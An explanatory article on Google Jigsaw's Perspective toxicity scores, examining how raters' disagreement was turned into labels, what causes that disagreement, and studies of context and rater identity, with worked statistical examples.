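# Google Jigsaw's research on rater disagreement and subjectivity in toxicity labeling

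## How did Jigsaw turn raters' opinions into a toxicity score?

Jigsaw is a unit of Google that builds technology against online harassment, censorship and digital attacks. In 2017 it launched Perspective, a free service that gives a piece of text, typically a comment under a news article or in a forum, a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests using the score to give commenters feedback, help moderators work through comments, or let readers filter what they see. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 papers that use or study it. The service is now in its last weeks. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw promises to keep it active until December 31, 2026, and attributes the closure to advances in AI and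 falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Every toxicity score is based on the opinions of raters Jigsaw paid to judge comments. These raters often disagreed, and following a single comment from rater to score shows what happened to their disagreement.

### What Jigsaw asked

Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition therefore concerns a comment's effect on readers as much as its content. In her 2019 slides, *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman describes the aim as classifying "the emotional impact of language", and the question she reproduces asks about the rater's own reaction: is this comment "likely to make you leave a discussion?" Two raters can understand this question the same way and answer it honestly but still disagree, because one would leave and the other would stay. Hartmann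 and colleagues point out that the rating scheme was also looser than the public definition, because raters could call a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists the four answers a rater could choose: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. Jigsaw also asked raters about particular kinds of toxicity, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack (hostility toward people for something like their religion or race). Each of these questions produces its own label, and Perspective returns a separate score for each. In Vasserman's example, the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" gets 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 for insult, 0.4 for profanity, 0.2 for identity attack and 0.1 for threat. The scores need not add up to 1, because a comment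 can be both insulting and threatening.

### Seven raters out of ten

Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment toxic or very toxic, two call it not toxic, and one cannot decide. Training a classifier on the comment requires reducing these answers to a single label. The traditional choice is the majority label, which here is 1 because most raters called the comment toxic or very toxic. For Perspective, Jigsaw instead chose the rater fraction, the share of raters who gave either of those answers, which here is 0.7. Jigsaw's developer documentation, which the third-party moderation console ModsysML reproduces, describes using three to ten raters per comment and labeling a comment 0.6 if six of ten called it toxic.

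The majority label doesn't show the size of the majority, so a comment that all ten raters called toxic gets the same 1 as a comment that split them six to four. The fraction of raters who called a comment toxic does show this, but it counts "toxic" and "very toxic" alike, so 0.7 shows how many raters objected and not how strongly. Jigsaw later tried to measure strength in the competition *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* by showing raters two comments at a time and asking which was more toxic. An undecided rater also lowers the fraction as much as a rater who saw nothing wrong. Finally, the fraction doesn't show who the dissenters were. They may have misread the comment, or they may belong to a group for whom its words have another meaning.

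Ten people are also a small sample. If 70 percent of all possible raters would object to a comment, the fraction who object in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 0.14, so a label of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be unusual. With three raters, the only possible labels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had 1,983 comments from one of Jigsaw's datasets rated again. They found that five ratings per comment were enough to capture the meaningful patterns of disagreement, but some of Perspective's training comments had fewer.

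The step from label to score happens in training. A classifier predicts a number *p* for a comment, a penalty measures how far *p* lies from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier to bring the penalty down. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, a study of Wikipedia by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, used a standard penalty, the cross-entropy. For a label *y* it is

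−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

With a majority label of 1, the penalty keeps shrinking as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier toward certainty. With a rater fraction of 0.7, the penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at *p* = 0.99. A classifier trained on fractions therefore does best by predicting the share of raters who would object.

Wulczyn and colleagues explain that the meaning of a score depends on the training labels. A model trained on fractions predicts the share of raters who would object to a comment, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most raters would. If 70 percent of all raters object to a comment, at least six of ten randomly chosen raters will object about 85 percent of the time, so the comment should score 0.70 under the first method and about 0.85 under the second.

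Jigsaw presents the score as the chance that a reader will object to a text. If seven of ten raters object, and the next reader is much like them, that chance is about 70 percent. In an early description of the service, Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective, instead explained the score as a text's similarity to comments that people had called toxic. By 2022, a later version of Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* described it as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, and Jigsaw's developer documentation equates a score of 0.9 with nine people out of ten. This interpretation holds only if readers resemble the raters and if the model's scores match the actual shares of people who object, which Hartmann and colleagues deny.

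The score is also ambiguous. In the copy that ModsysML hosts, Jigsaw advises large teams of moderators to spend extra time on comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7, because the model is uncertain about them. But a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model can't predict what raters would think or that it has good grounds for predicting an even split. A moderator would want to treat those cases differently, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

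Jigsaw trained Perspective's models on millions of comments from sources such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. For languages with less material, it machine-translated labeled English comments and kept raters' labels for the translations.

### The Wikipedia study

The evidence that fractions make better training labels comes from the 2017 study by Wulczyn and colleagues. They asked raters whether a comment contains a personal attack, which is a narrower question than the one about toxicity. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Only about 1 percent of a random sample were attacks, too few to train a model on, so the team added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. In total, 4,053 raters labeled 115,737 comments, and each comment received at least ten ratings.

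Some of the team's choices reduced disagreement before anyone measured it. The team tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. Raters also had to get 70 percent right on test questions written by the researchers, which removed roughly the worst 2 percent of raters. Christopher Phipps, quoted in a blog post about the data (Rob, 2017), complained that the team had done little to check agreement and had relied on those test questions instead. Phipps has a point, because raters can fail a test with fixed answers either through carelessness or because they honestly disagree. But removing so few raters will not have changed the level of disagreement much.

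The team did in fact report an agreement coefficient, a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance. Theirs was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among raters of the same comment, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to comments at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The Wikipedia ratings scored 0.45, which the authors call typical of crowdsourced work on online abuse.

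Suppose, as an invented but realistic example, that 12 percent of all ratings are "attack". Two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset would then differ 21 percent of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). With an alpha of 0.45, two ratings of the same comment would differ 0.55 times as often, or about 12 percent of the time. Raters would agree on 88 percent of pairs, but chance alone would produce 79 percent agreement.

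The team compared the two kinds of label by training four versions of a simple classifier, each once on majority labels and once on rater fractions. Their first measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment (here, an attack) above a random harmless one. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless comments score 0.5 and 0.1, the classifier orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Calculating AUC requires a yes-or-no label for each comment, so the team used the majority label. Their second measure was the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the rater fractions, which shows how well the two orderings match.

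The table gives the results of Wulczyn and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

| Classifier and text features | AUC, trained on majority labels | AUC, trained on rater fractions | Rank correlation, majority labels | Rank correlation, rater fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
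| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

The jump in rank correlation is large but not very surprising, as the paper acknowledges, because a classifier trained only on majority labels has no information about fractions. The AUC columns are more interesting, because there the target is the majority label itself, and the classifiers trained on fractions still predict it better in all four cases. A likely reason is that a comment on which raters split six to four could easily have gone the other way with different raters, and rounding its label from 0.6 to 1 removes that information. The gains are small, from 0.06 to 0.93 points, and are reported without error bars. They support the claim that keeping the disagreement does no harm and probably helps, but they don't show a big improvement in predicting what most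 raters think.

The team then asked how many people the classifier could replace. They collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 further comments and randomly split each comment's ratings in half. Ten ratings served as the truth, and the team tested how well pools of one to ten of the others predicted it. A single rater reached an AUC of 88.5, three raters 95.5, five raters 97.1 and ten raters 98.5. The classifier reached 97.2. Its rank correlation was 66.0, between the 64.8 of three raters and the 68.3 of five. The team concluded that running the classifier is as good as having three people rate each comment, though on AUC alone it did about as well as five.

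Agreement in this experiment peaked at a rank correlation of only 71.1, between the pooled ratings of ten people and those of ten others who rated the same comments. The figure is low partly because most of the comments are harmless, so their order at the bottom of the scale is close to arbitrary. But the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic also shifts when the raters change, even when there are ten of them.

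A high AUC can also mislead when attacks are rare. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a cut-off that produced as many false alarms as misses. At that cut-off, 63 percent of the comments the classifier flagged were attacks by the majority label, and it caught 63 percent of all attacks. The researchers acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors, and they ended by asking who defines the truth for a property like personal attack.

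### Civil Comments

Jigsaw then collected ratings of toxicity itself. Its *Research* page lists a set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that some 5,000 raters judged for toxicity, followed by a much larger set, Civil Comments. That set is named after a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the company behind the plugin left its public comments in an open archive when it shut down, and Jigsaw had around two million of them rated. The published toxicity label is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic. When a comment was a reply, raters did not see the comment it answered, so they judged sarcastic replies without the remarks that had provoked them.

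Borkan and colleagues built the dataset to test whether classifiers give unfairly high scores to comments that merely mention a group. For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities were mentioned. Overall, 8 percent of the comments counted as toxic, compared with 28 percent of those that mentioned homosexuality. Testing fairness on such data requires treating the raters' labels as true, which Borkan and colleagues acknowledge is a significant assumption that does not always hold. To address this, they collected many ratings per comment, which averages out carelessness but not a view that most of the raters share.

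At first researchers could see only the pooled fractions, but Jigsaw later released the individual ratings from almost 9,000 raters. VentureBeat reported that most comments had three to ten ratings, while a few had up to thousands because of how Jigsaw sampled comments and checked accuracy. Borkan and two Jigsaw colleagues, Jeffrey Sorensen and Lucy Vasserman, invited the rest of the industry to use the release to explore open questions, and wrote that "capturing the nuance of human opinion" was too much for any one team. One of those questions was how to weight raters. A rater fraction counts every answer equally, but Jigsaw suspected that a model might become more accurate if some raters counted for more than others, depending on their expertise or background. Testing this requires the individual ratings. Jigsaw left the idea to future work, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan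 and colleagues, 2022) later took up the question of background.

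## Why do raters disagree about the same comment?

Whether some raters should count for more than others depends on why they disagree. Ignoring dissenters improves a classifier if they misread the comment, but if they understood it and objected anyway, ignoring them discards the reaction Jigsaw set out to measure.

*Crowdsourcing Subjective Tasks* (2019), a six-page conference paper by Lora Aroyo, Lucas Dixon, Nithum Thain, Olivia Redfield and Rachel Rosen, addresses why raters disagree about the same comment. Jigsaw describes it as a discussion of open questions about crowdsourcing toxicity ratings and a survey of recent work. It therefore offers a set of distinctions rather than an experiment.

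*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an earlier distinction, still in use, between two causes of disagreement. Some topics call for a judgment based on personal preference or experience, and two raters may hold different opinions. In other cases, the comment or the instructions are ambiguous.

Raters may disagree because some tolerate more rudeness than others. Everyone can understand an invented comment like "That's a silly plan and you should have known better," but one rater might not mind it while another would leave the discussion. Raters who tolerate the same amount of rudeness may still disagree because they interpret a comment differently. Some will read "Well, that was brilliant" as praise and others as sarcasm. Raters can also interpret the instructions differently. If Jigsaw asks whether a comment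 would make them leave, some may say yes to one that is merely dull.

### Signal or error?

Aroyo had defended disagreement among raters before she wrote about toxicity. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) listed seven "myths" about human labeling, including that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that detailed guidelines help. For evidence, Aroyo and Welty asked raters which relation a sentence from a medical text expressed between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. Raters all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat typhus, and the disagreement reflected this ambiguity.

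Aroyo and Welty turned this information into a clarity score for each sentence. They counted the votes for each relation, divided each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, and took the highest result. A unanimous vote gives 1, and an even split between two relations gives 0.71. They then gave unclear sentences less weight in training and testing. A follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), adds that most datasets never record such splits, because they use too few raters or keep only the majority's answer.

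Aroyo and Welty's argument applies only partly to toxicity. In the medical task, disagreement usually means that a sentence is vague, but raters can disagree over a clear insult. Their disagreement is still informative, but about the raters as well as the text. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) uses the argument this way to explain why raters' social and cultural backgrounds matter.

Aroyo and Welty accepted that careless raters or badly designed tasks cause some disagreement, though the opposing view is that they cause most of it. They flagged a rater as low-quality if that person regularly disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other individual. Before checking, they removed the least clear sentences so that raters weren't penalized for getting a batch with many of them. They report that these measures were more than 90 percent effective at identifying poor raters. Checking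 for agreement between individuals gives a minority view some protection, provided enough people who share it rated the same items.

They also agreed that detailed guidelines reduce disagreement, but objected that guidelines can do this by making raters agree on an answer they might not believe. One set of guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from "the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital.

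Checking each rater against the majority is simpler, but it works badly for toxicity. Only 8 percent of Civil Comments count as toxic, so someone who clicked "not toxic" every time without reading would match the majority on about 92 percent of them. A careful rater who takes offense more easily than most could do worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labeled more consistently when asked to answer as they thought most others would, but that is a different question from what they themselves thought.

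Pay can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and concluded that raters who fear losing payment suppress their own views and guess what the employer wants. Their labels then agree without showing what they think. The paper also criticizes agreement coefficients for penalizing honest differences. That is a good reason not to judge data quality by a coefficient, but coefficients are still useful for describing how much raters differ.

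### Four groups of causes

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature on toxicity and sorts the causes of disagreement into four groups: the raters, the comment, the task description and randomness. Its co-authors include Ian Kivlichan, who also worked on the 2022 identity experiment, and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google.

Raters differ in what they know, what they believe and how they work. Some misstate where they live to qualify for better-paid tasks and then misunderstand local terms. A sports fan may find an insult to their own team toxic and a similar insult to its rival harmless. Other raters save time by scanning for swear words, so they miss abuse that contains none. Zhang and colleagues cite a classifier that made the same mistake and labeled "She looks like a horse" harmless. Beliefs also change, so the same person may rate a comment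 differently a year later.

Raters may disagree because a comment contains new slang, deliberate misspellings or words from another language. A hurried rater may also overlook a short insult in a long post. Quotations are harder still, because when someone repeats an insult to condemn it, some raters judge the quoted words and others judge the writer's purpose.

Instructions could tell raters how to treat quotations, but many don't. They may also leave out the surrounding conversation, in which case raters imagine one. One rater may excuse a harsh reply because they assume it answers an insult, while another assumes it was unprovoked. Finally, raters sometimes click the wrong button, or waver over a borderline comment and might answer differently if asked again.

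These groups overlap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and their survey doesn't estimate how much disagreement each cause produces.

### Reducible and irreducible disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish reducible disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which remains because it comes from differing opinions. They want a classifier to predict whether an average reader would find a comment toxic, but its training data show whether a rater with limited time and attention found it toxic. Reducible disagreement creates the gap between these two judgments.

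It is rarely possible to tell from the ratings alone which kind of disagreement is present. Suppose 30 percent of readers would object to comment A however much they knew about it. Another 30 percent would object to comment B, but only because they misread it without seeing the remark it answers. The expected fraction of raters who object is 0.3 for both comments, and hiring more raters would only make that estimate more precise.

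Careless clicks blur the picture further. If a share *q* of raters objects to a comment and each rater hits the wrong button with probability *e*, the expected rater fraction is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*.

With an error rate of 5 percent, a comment that offends nobody averages 0.05, and one that offends a fifth of raters averages 0.23.

To separate the causes, researchers have to vary the task, for example by showing more context, allowing more time or asking the same person twice. Even that won't settle every case. A rater who flags every swear word may be skimming, or may sincerely find swearing toxic. Experience of belonging to a group is even harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a form of expertise, which would make the resulting disagreement reducible, but they also say that it shapes the opinions behind irreducible disagreement. If a gay rater recognizes a friendly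 use of a word that others take for a slur, the others could learn this from an explanation but might still react to the word differently.

### Showing raters the previous comment

Missing context is one of the easier causes to test, because researchers can supply it. The comment "Great argument!" looks like praise until a rater sees that it replies to a post calling someone "inherently stupid".

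In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of raters. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The team averaged each group's three ratings per comment and rounded the result to toxic or not toxic. The label differed for 13 comments (5.2 percent), of which nine were toxic only with context and four only without it. Only 11 comments were labeled toxic without context and 16 with it, so the changes affected a large share of the comments a moderator would care about.

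Any two groups of three raters would probably have disagreed on some labels. The nine-to-four split is also weak evidence that context raises toxicity ratings, since 13 coin tosses produce at least nine heads about 13 percent of the time. The team's larger sample is more convincing. Among 10,000 comments rated alone, 0.6 percent counted as toxic, compared with 1.5 percent of 10,000 others rated in context.

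A second experiment had the opposite result. In *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) asked five new raters to judge each of 10,000 Civil Comments posts alongside the preceding post. The fraction of raters who called a post toxic stayed the same as in the original ratings for 66.1 percent of posts, fell for 24.2 percent and rose for 9.6 percent. When the team converted the fractions to yes-or-no labels, 94.7 percent of the labels didn't change. Xenos and colleagues call the drop in toxicity consistent with the 2020 study, although toxicity rose with context in both of that study's samples.

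Much of the drop may come from the number of raters. The original posts had ten ratings each and the new ones had five. When objections are rare, a group of ten raters is about twice as likely as a group of five to include someone who objects. The fraction of raters objecting would therefore fall about twice as often as it rose even if context changed nobody's mind. In the experiment, it fell 2.5 times as often as it rose. The new raters also came from a pool selected for accuracy, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference to context.

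For some comments the effect was large. Seventy percent of raters objected to a reply accusing someone of bigotry when they saw it alone, but none did after seeing the post it answered. In a longer version of the study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used a model to pick 250 posts likely to depend on context. Raters found the preceding post helpful more often for these than for 250 random posts.

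If missing context caused much of the disagreement, raters who saw the context should agree more. In the 2020 study's small test of 123 texts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, which shows no sign of improvement. Showing raters more of the conversation might help, but when Pavlopoulos and colleagues included several earlier comments, raters tended to ignore them all.

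### Subtler faults

Agreement also depends on what researchers ask raters to find. For *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues worked with Dixon, Thain and Jigsaw's Jeffrey Sorensen on a dataset of 44,355 comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Their 588 raters looked for faults that can spoil a discussion without being openly abusive, and judged whether each comment belonged in a healthy conversation.

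| Trait | Share of comments given the label | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic, insulting or trolling | 4.7% | 0.39 |
| Condescending or patronizing | 5.5% | 0.36 |
| Hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 |
| (Unfair) generalization | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| Unhealthy overall | 7.5% | 0.26 |

All these values are below the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues found for personal attacks. The lowest is for the most open-ended question, whether the comment has a place in a healthy conversation.

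Price and colleagues reworded the questions to try to improve agreement and data quality, but more precise and comprehensive definitions improved neither. Short explanations worked best. This is evidence against vague definitions as the cause of the disagreement, although raters given a definition of sarcasm may still have to decide the difficult cases themselves.

Carelessness caused some of the disagreement. Raters spent an average of 12 to 13 seconds on each comment, and one of them judged that "You are an ignorant asshole" was not needlessly hostile. To catch such errors, the team hid one test comment in every batch of seven. It removed raters who scored below 78 percent and discarded all their earlier ratings. Agreement among the remaining raters rose steadily as the team raised the required score. That suggests some of the disagreement could be reduced, but a stricter test also favors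 people who think like the researchers who wrote its answers. The team tried to limit this by testing only clear cases and rarely testing the overall "healthy" question.

Raters can also agree because they share a blind spot. For example, raters labeled "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" sarcastic with 72 percent confidence, but the team had recruited no raters living in either country.

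### "And" or "or"?

Jigsaw also introduced an avoidable ambiguity, which Hartmann and colleagues identified. Its public definition requires a comment to both be rude and drive people away, while its rating scheme required either one. Friendly banter full of insults can meet only the first condition, and the same long, polite complaint posted under every article may meet only the second.

Suppose 40 percent of raters find a comment rude and 10 percent would leave the discussion because of it. At most 10 percent should call it toxic under the public definition, but at least 40 percent should under the rating scheme, a gap of at least 30 percentage points from the same reactions. Raters who consider only rudeness will also disagree with those who consider only whether they would leave. Clearer wording could remove this source of disagreement, though Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate how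 many labels it affected.

Some vagueness is deliberate. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how researchers collect labels, includes a toxicity project that defined the term as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". The team left the definition somewhat open because it believed that overly specific instructions don't improve answers to subjective questions. It also told raters to expect disagreement, hoping they would draw on their own experience. This approach makes sense when researchers want raters' opinions, such as on how much rudeness is too much, but it doesn't justify making raters guess whether a comment must meet one condition or both.

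## Does a rater's identity change the label?

If raters judge toxicity from their own experience, people with different experiences may label the same comment differently. Goyal and colleagues tested this with African American and LGBTQ raters. They chose these groups because earlier studies had found Perspective biased against both. It was, for example, more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

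### Three pools, the same comments

The experiment used two specialized rater pools, which are groups of raters recruited for their self-described identity. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in the other as LGBTQ, and those in a separate control pool as neither. A random control group would have been closer to normal practice, but it would have included members of both groups and made the comparison less clear.

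An outside company recruited English speakers aged 18 to 35 in the United States. Candidates had to answer at least 75 percent of 50 screening questions correctly, and the company chose the highest scorers. It placed anyone who was both African American and LGBTQ in only one pool.

Each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. The team had picked 8,500 that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, producing 382,500 ratings, which Google has published. The toxicity scale ran from −2 (very toxic) through −1 (toxic) and 0 (unsure) to 1 (not toxic).

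### Small differences on average

Goyal and colleagues compared the pools using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the table, a value below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label than the specialized pool.

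| Label | Control against LGBTQ | Control against African American |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If LGBTQ raters called 20 percent of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3 percent toxic. The ratio for threats is further from 1, but threats are rare, so the difference in percentage points is still small. If African American raters saw a threat in 2 percent of comments, a ratio of 0.714 would mean the control pool saw one in 1.4 percent.

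The Perspective API website says the experiment showed that identity plays a "statistically significant role" in ratings. This matches the paper, but with 382,500 ratings even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Goyal and colleagues call the differences relatively small.

The average can be small even when there are large disagreements, if they cancel out. The regressions also have no term for a comment's subject, so they don't show whether African American raters differed more on comments about African Americans, which was one of the study's two research questions.

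### Comments the pools judged oppositely

The average toxicity ratings of the control pool and each specialized pool differed by at least one point on about 12 percent of comments. The differences went in both directions. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, found this comment toxic: "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.56. The African American raters may have read it as sarcasm about a double standard. Another comment complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and no control raters did.

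Goyal and colleagues argue that both kinds of disagreement matter for a classifier. A classifier trained only on control ratings would penalize the first comment and let the second through. They also note that Perspective's scores were usually closer to the control pool's ratings. Of the 12 examples they print, Perspective's score is closer to the control pool's rater fraction in eight, closer to the specialized pool's in three, and equally far from both in one.

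The team chose these examples for their connection to identity from the 100 comments with the largest differences. Some opposite verdicts would occur by chance. If every rater had a 50 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, two groups of five would reach unanimous but opposite answers on about one comment in 500. A few such cases would therefore occur even if only a modest number of the 25,500 comments were evenly disputed.

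When the two pools disagreed by a large margin, the control pool more often gave the harsher rating, which seems to conflict with the odds ratios. A greater number of small differences in the opposite direction may have outweighed these large ones, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

### How much disagreement would chance produce?

Two groups of five raters will sometimes differ by a point even if they come from the same population. Suppose, as an illustration, that individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1. This is roughly the spread when 40 percent of raters say "toxic" and the rest "not toxic". The difference between two averages of five then has a standard deviation of

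√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63.

A difference of at least one point would occur about 11 percent of the time, close to the 12 percent that Goyal and colleagues observed. With a standard deviation of 0.8, which corresponds to an 80–20 split, it would occur about 5 percent of the time. It would never occur on comments that all raters find harmless. The baseline therefore depends on how many comments were disputed, and without that baseline, the 12 percent figure can't show an effect of identity.

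The paper's other evidence is that 71 percent of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 49 percent of those with no difference. But the team chose two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71 percent is only slightly above what a random selection from them would give. The 49 percent could be low because two pools are most likely to get exactly the same average when everyone finds a comment harmless, and comments that mention identities are more often toxic or disputed. Such comments could therefore divide any two groups of raters, including two halves of the control pool.

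Shuffling the raters would be a better test. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) does this with other data. It randomly reassigns raters' politics and demographics, recalculates agreement within and between groups, and counts how often the shuffled result is more extreme than the real one. The same method could show how often randomly formed pools would disagree as much as the real ones did. The public data contain the individual ratings needed for this test, and Goyal and colleagues invited others to replicate their results.

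### Ratings by the same person

A related problem with the significance tests is that one person's ratings aren't independent. A strict rater will be strict on hundreds of comments, so a few strict raters can shift a pool's average. The regression included rater identifiers, but its tests have only three degrees of freedom, far too few to estimate each rater's strictness separately.

The standard correction multiplies the variance of an average by

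1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose each pool had 200 raters and ρ were 0.05. Each person would have rated about 640 comments, and the margins of error would be almost six times as wide. The 95 percent interval for toxicity between the control and LGBTQ pools would grow from 0.94–0.98 to about 0.86–1.07, which includes no difference. The interval for threats between the control and African American pools would be about 0.56–0.91, so that result would survive. These inputs are invented, and accounting for the fact that all pools rated the same comments would narrow the intervals somewhat.

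Other parts of the design could have made the pools look more or less alike. Screening may have removed some honest dissent, although the team left out ambiguous questions about the two groups. Raters could also discuss the task in a chatroom that the team offered for emotional support, and this may have brought their views closer together. Raters knew that the study assigned them to pools by identity, and some may have answered as representatives of their group. The pools may also have differed in politics, education or other ways that affect ratings.

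### What the classifiers learned

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the rater fractions from each of the three pools and compared the classifiers with Perspective. The table gives each classifier's AUC (higher is better). HateCheck is a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors, and the synthetic test is an earlier Jigsaw dataset.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic test |
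|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| LGBTQ | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| African American | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

"Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?" emphasizes that a classifier trained on a small dataset from a specialized pool can beat one trained on far more data. Both the LGBTQ classifier and the control classifier did so on HateCheck, so the raters' identity can't explain the whole gap. All three classifiers were trained on a dataset in which most comments mentioned an identity, which may have helped on a test about hate speech.

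The three new classifiers can be compared more fairly with each other because they learned from the same comments. The LGBTQ classifier did best of the three on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, while the African American classifier did best on Civil Comments and worst on HateCheck. The paper gives no error bars, so some of these differences may come from randomness in training. The tests' labels also didn't come from specialized pools, so a classifier that had accurately learned LGBTQ raters' views could lose points wherever those views differ from the labels. Goyal and colleagues raise this problem when they ask who gets to decide which classifier is best.

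More direct evidence comes from a test for unfair treatment of identity terms. It calculates AUC using toxic comments without a given term and harmless comments with it, so a low value means the classifier often gives the harmless comments higher toxicity scores than the toxic ones. The control classifier did relatively poorly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ classifier did better on all four, though only slightly on "gay". The African American classifier did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". The control classifier gave a score of 0.52 to one comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.12.

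### Why ask the people targeted?

Besides citing these statistics, Goyal and colleagues justify specialized pools by arguing that members of a group may recognize insults that outsiders miss, as well as friendly or ironic language that outsiders mistake for abuse. Group members also experience the consequences when a classifier makes either mistake. Earlier researchers recruited activists as expert raters. Activists are hard to find in large numbers, but commercial companies can recruit raters by identity. Goyal and colleagues recommend using specialized pools for comments that mention an identity, to check whether groups disagree.

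This is a reasonable recommendation even if most checks find no difference, because the mistakes would affect the people whose views were missing. But it doesn't cover what a developer should do when a difference appears. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to resolve disagreements between pools, especially for people who belong to several groups. They studied only two groups, treated identity as yes or no, and couldn't easily separate comments by a community from comments about it. They also acknowledge that members of a marginalized group can be biased against it.

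*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a later study, covered more groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Jewish people, Muslims and women. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic.

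Some of the overall figure may also be due to chance. If every rater had a 20 percent chance of calling a post toxic, the majority labels of two random groups of three would differ 19 percent of the time. A consistent tilt in one direction is better evidence that identity matters, because chance disagreements should go both ways. However, raters had to judge whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outsiders were guessing someone else's reaction. Jigsaw instead asked raters about toxicity in general.

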